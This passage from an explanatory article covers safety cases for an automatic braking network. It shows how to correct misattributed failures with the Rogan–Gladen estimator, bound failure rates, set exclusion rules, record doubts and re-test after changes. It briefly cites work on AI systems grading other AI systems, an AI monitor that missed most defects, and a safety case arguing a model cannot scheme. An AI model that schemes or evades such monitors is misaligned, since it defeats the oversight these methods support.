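The method lowers belief in the claim linked to the SPI, whatever caused the violation, so a dirty lens could reduce confidence in the network. This is acceptable as an immediate precaution if engineers can later restore that confidence and lower belief in the sensor claim instead. Herd and colleagues recommend separate subclaims for leading and lagging indicators to avoid counting the same problem twice.

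### Correcting for wrong attributions

Investigators sometimes attribute failures to the wrong component, and these mistakes may not cancel out. In an illustrative set of 50 failures, they label 20 as non-model and 30 as network failures. Their procedure wrongly excuses 20 per cent of network failures and correctly labels 95 per cent of the others. If N is the true number of network failures, the expected number of network labels is 0.8N from real network failures plus 0.05(50 − N) from the rest:

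0.8N + 0.05(50 − N) = 30

0.75N = 27.5

N ≈ 36.7.

The estimated number of network failures is therefore about 37, not 30. This estimate adds about seven of the 20 failures attributed to other components and subtracts fewer than one of the 30 attributed to the network.

This calculation is an application of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the general formula:

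true share = (observed share + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

Here α is the proportion of network failures that investigators label correctly, and β is the proportion of other failures that they label correctly. With an observed share of 0.6, the true share is 0.55 / 0.75, or 73 per cent. If α + β = 1, investigators are equally likely to blame the network whether or not it was responsible, so the formula fails. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the estimator to AI systems that grade other AI systems, the result becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero.

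### Measuring the investigators' error rates

The carmaker can estimate α and β with fault injection. Engineers create 100 failures with known non-model causes, such as fogged lenses, late frames or corrupted computations. They add 100 network failures, taken from test-track recordings in which the network missed a dummy even though the lens was clean and the processor had passed its checks. They mix the cases and give investigators only the records that a customer's car would store. If the investigators correctly attribute 80 of the network failures and 95 of the others, the estimates are 0.8 for α and 0.95 for β.

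Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. With 100 test cases of each type, the standard error is about 5 of the 50 failures, so the 95 per cent interval for the estimate of 37 is about 27 to 47. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 50 real failures.

Too few test cases can also make the correction nearly useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent. The correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the data used to check the test included only 32 people without HIV.

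The error rates must also apply to real failures, which may be harder to attribute than injected ones. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, found that reviewers raised false alarms in 57.9 per cent of the hardest cases in a blind test. It assumed a rate of 5 to 10 per cent for groups of easier cases, so it corrected each group separately. The carmaker should do the same, for example by making one correction for cases with a completely fogged lens and another for cases with a light smear near a pedestrian in a dark coat.

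The result is sensitive to α. If investigators wrongly excuse 10 per cent of network failures, the network caused an estimated 32 of the 50 failures. If they wrongly excuse 40 per cent, the estimate rises to all 50.

### What happens when three failures disappear

Safety-critical failures are usually rare, so excusing a few can greatly change the statistical evidence. If failures are independent and the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of μ at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is only 5 per cent. For three failures,

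e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.05,

which gives μ = 7.75. For no failures, the equation is e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = ln 20, or about 3.0. Excusing all three failures as non-model thus lowers the upper bound on the expected count from 7.75 to 3.0.

The table applies these bounds to 50,000 encounters with frames that met the contract. The network's limit is 10 misses in 100,000.

| Failures counted against the network | Upper bound on expected count | Upper bound per 100,000 encounters |
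|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.75 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.0 |

With three failures, the data do not support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Excusing two of them would make the claim appear supported. But three failures don't refute the claim either. A network exactly at its limit would miss an average of five pedestrians in 50,000 encounters, and would miss ten or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Any result from two to nine failures neither supports nor refutes the claim.

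If the investigators excuse all three failures, the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot recover them, because the observed share of network failures is zero and the formula gives −0.05 / 0.75, a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem in a language model that checked the work of AI agents and flagged no defects in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

Engineers can still correct the upper bound if they know α. If investigators recognise 80 per cent of network failures, the expected number of network labels is at least 0.8μ. If they assign no such labels, the bound on μ is 3.0 / 0.8 = 3.75, or 7.5 per 100,000 encounters, which is still within the limit. But if investigators recognise only 20 per cent, roughly the language model's detection rate for defect patterns, the bound rises to 15, or 30 per 100,000.

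### Rules for excluding a failure

In *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black describe how an unsafe component can keep a clean record indefinitely. After each accident, its makers argue that it cannot be responsible because it has never caused an accident before. The paper adds that companies may have economic reasons to misrepresent the causes of failures.

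To prevent this, the carmaker should write its exclusion criteria before it sees the failures. An investigator may remove a failure from the network's count only if the recorded frame fails the automatic contract check or a replay locates the error in another component. A plausible explanation, such as glare, is not enough. If the network also missed the same pedestrian in earlier, clean frames, those misses still count against it.

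People who did not develop the network should review the decision about which component caused the failure. *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, requires independent system engineers to review every failure report with an unknown cause. The carmaker's reviewers should also check a random sample of the failures attributed to the network. If developers can contest those failures but nobody checks the ones attributed to other components, the remaining errors will favour the network.

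Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* gives an example of why companies should not decide such matters alone. Two robotaxis from one company hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip. The company blamed the vehicle's position behind the tow truck, but later recalled its cars to correct the problem.

Each failure should have exactly one entry at component level and should always count at system level. The component entries, including "interaction" and "unknown", must then add up to the car's total. An unknown failure counts against the network, with a note that the cause is unresolved. An interaction failure keeps its own entry, but this category must not become an easy way to clear every component. The car's limits include no allowance for interactions because they were set on the assumption that the claims fit together without gaps, so even one interaction failure is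 a reason to look for a gap.

The system count must include failures that seem to be somebody else's fault. Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that human drivers keep running into it. The robotaxi could crash twice as often as a human driver, even if the other driver were to blame every time. Koopman therefore recommends counting all crashes as well as those the robotaxi was to blame for. The braking car needs both counts too, because the network's count guides repairs and the total shows how often the car failed.

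After a repair, the failure remains in the record of the version in which it occurred, and the repaired version needs its own evidence.

### Recording doubts in the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. Under the method described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a completed safety case records the defeaters its developers have responded to, so reviewers can see which objections the developers considered.

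For example, the network misses a pedestrian behind a smear covering 3 per cent of the view, although the contract allows smears of up to 5 per cent. The engineers find that their tests placed smears at random, so the smears seldom covered a pedestrian. Under the claim about the network, they record a doubt about whether it detects pedestrians behind smears, and attach the recording, the reviewer's name and the test that would resolve the doubt. If the network finds enough pedestrians in that test, they link the results to the doubt and mark it as answered. If it doesn't, they have to change the network or the contract.

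*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of doubt that may remain. The smear example is an evidential doubt because it concerns the quality of the tests. Contextual doubts concern the surroundings, such as garages that fit a different type of windscreen. The other two concern the argument itself. Its logic may be faulty, or a logically valid step may rest on an assumption that is untrue of the car's actual use.

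Engineers should keep a record of the doubts they have resolved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests hiding doubts that no longer matter but preserving them in the case's history. If another smear obscures a pedestrian two years later, investigators can then see which tests convinced their predecessors that the doubt was resolved.

### Changes that require new tests

Most repairs change the system, so they can invalidate evidence that was still valid after the failure. The table lists the main triggers for updating the braking car's safety case.

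| Change | What engineers test again |
|---|---|
| New network weights | Network performance, tolerance of degraded images and equivalence on the car's processor |
| New camera, lens or windscreen | Compliance with the contract, and network performance on images from the new parts |
| New compiler, driver or processor version | Equivalence and computation time |
| New contract limit | The network's failure rate over the frames now included, and how often frames break the contract |
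| New monitor threshold | Missed faults and false alarms |
| Larger design domain | Every claim that depends on the added conditions |

New weights can also invalidate the input contract, whose limits depend on the old network's tolerance of blur and poor exposure.

Engineers should run these tests even when a change looks small. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a single wrong line of code can cause a catastrophe, and that a component's good record may not apply in a new setting. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket relied on such a record when they reused a navigation system from Ariane 4, and this contributed to the failure of flight 501. They had also left in a software function that Ariane 5 did not need, to avoid requalifying the system.

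Records from the road have the same limitation. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses operating data to increase confidence in a network's reliability, but its basic method assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes. After retraining, the braking car's network would again need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to support its limit. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have that many encounters in under a day and a half. It would be harder to show that none of them included an unnoticed miss.

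Software can help engineers find the evidence that a change affects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of such software for a factory vehicle that uses a camera to brake automatically. They labelled each piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" and expressed some assumptions as formulas. One assumption was that a false detection could not cause a rear-end collision if the following vehicle kept its distance. When conditions changed, the software could find the relevant evidence and check whether the formulas still held.

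Cheng and colleagues describe three levels of response. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers update only the parameters in the safety case. If some is no longer valid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the existing argument no longer fits the system, they have to redesign the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that also uses the cost of producing each piece of evidence to decide what to renew first.

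Automatic updating of safety cases is still limited. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists too much operating data, arguments that are hard to revise automatically and a lack of common standards among the obstacles to continuous updates. A simpler precaution is to state in advance when the safety case stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends setting such limits for AI systems on the model version, conditions of use and capabilities. For the braking car, the limits would include the versions of the weights, camera and compiler.

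New tests can take months, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that an automated vehicle in service should never be without a valid safety argument. While engineers investigate a weakness in rain, the carmaker could therefore lower the maximum speed at which the braking system operates in rain, or switch the system off in those conditions, and tell drivers. The safety case would then make a narrower claim, which must rest on evidence the failure has not cast doubt on.
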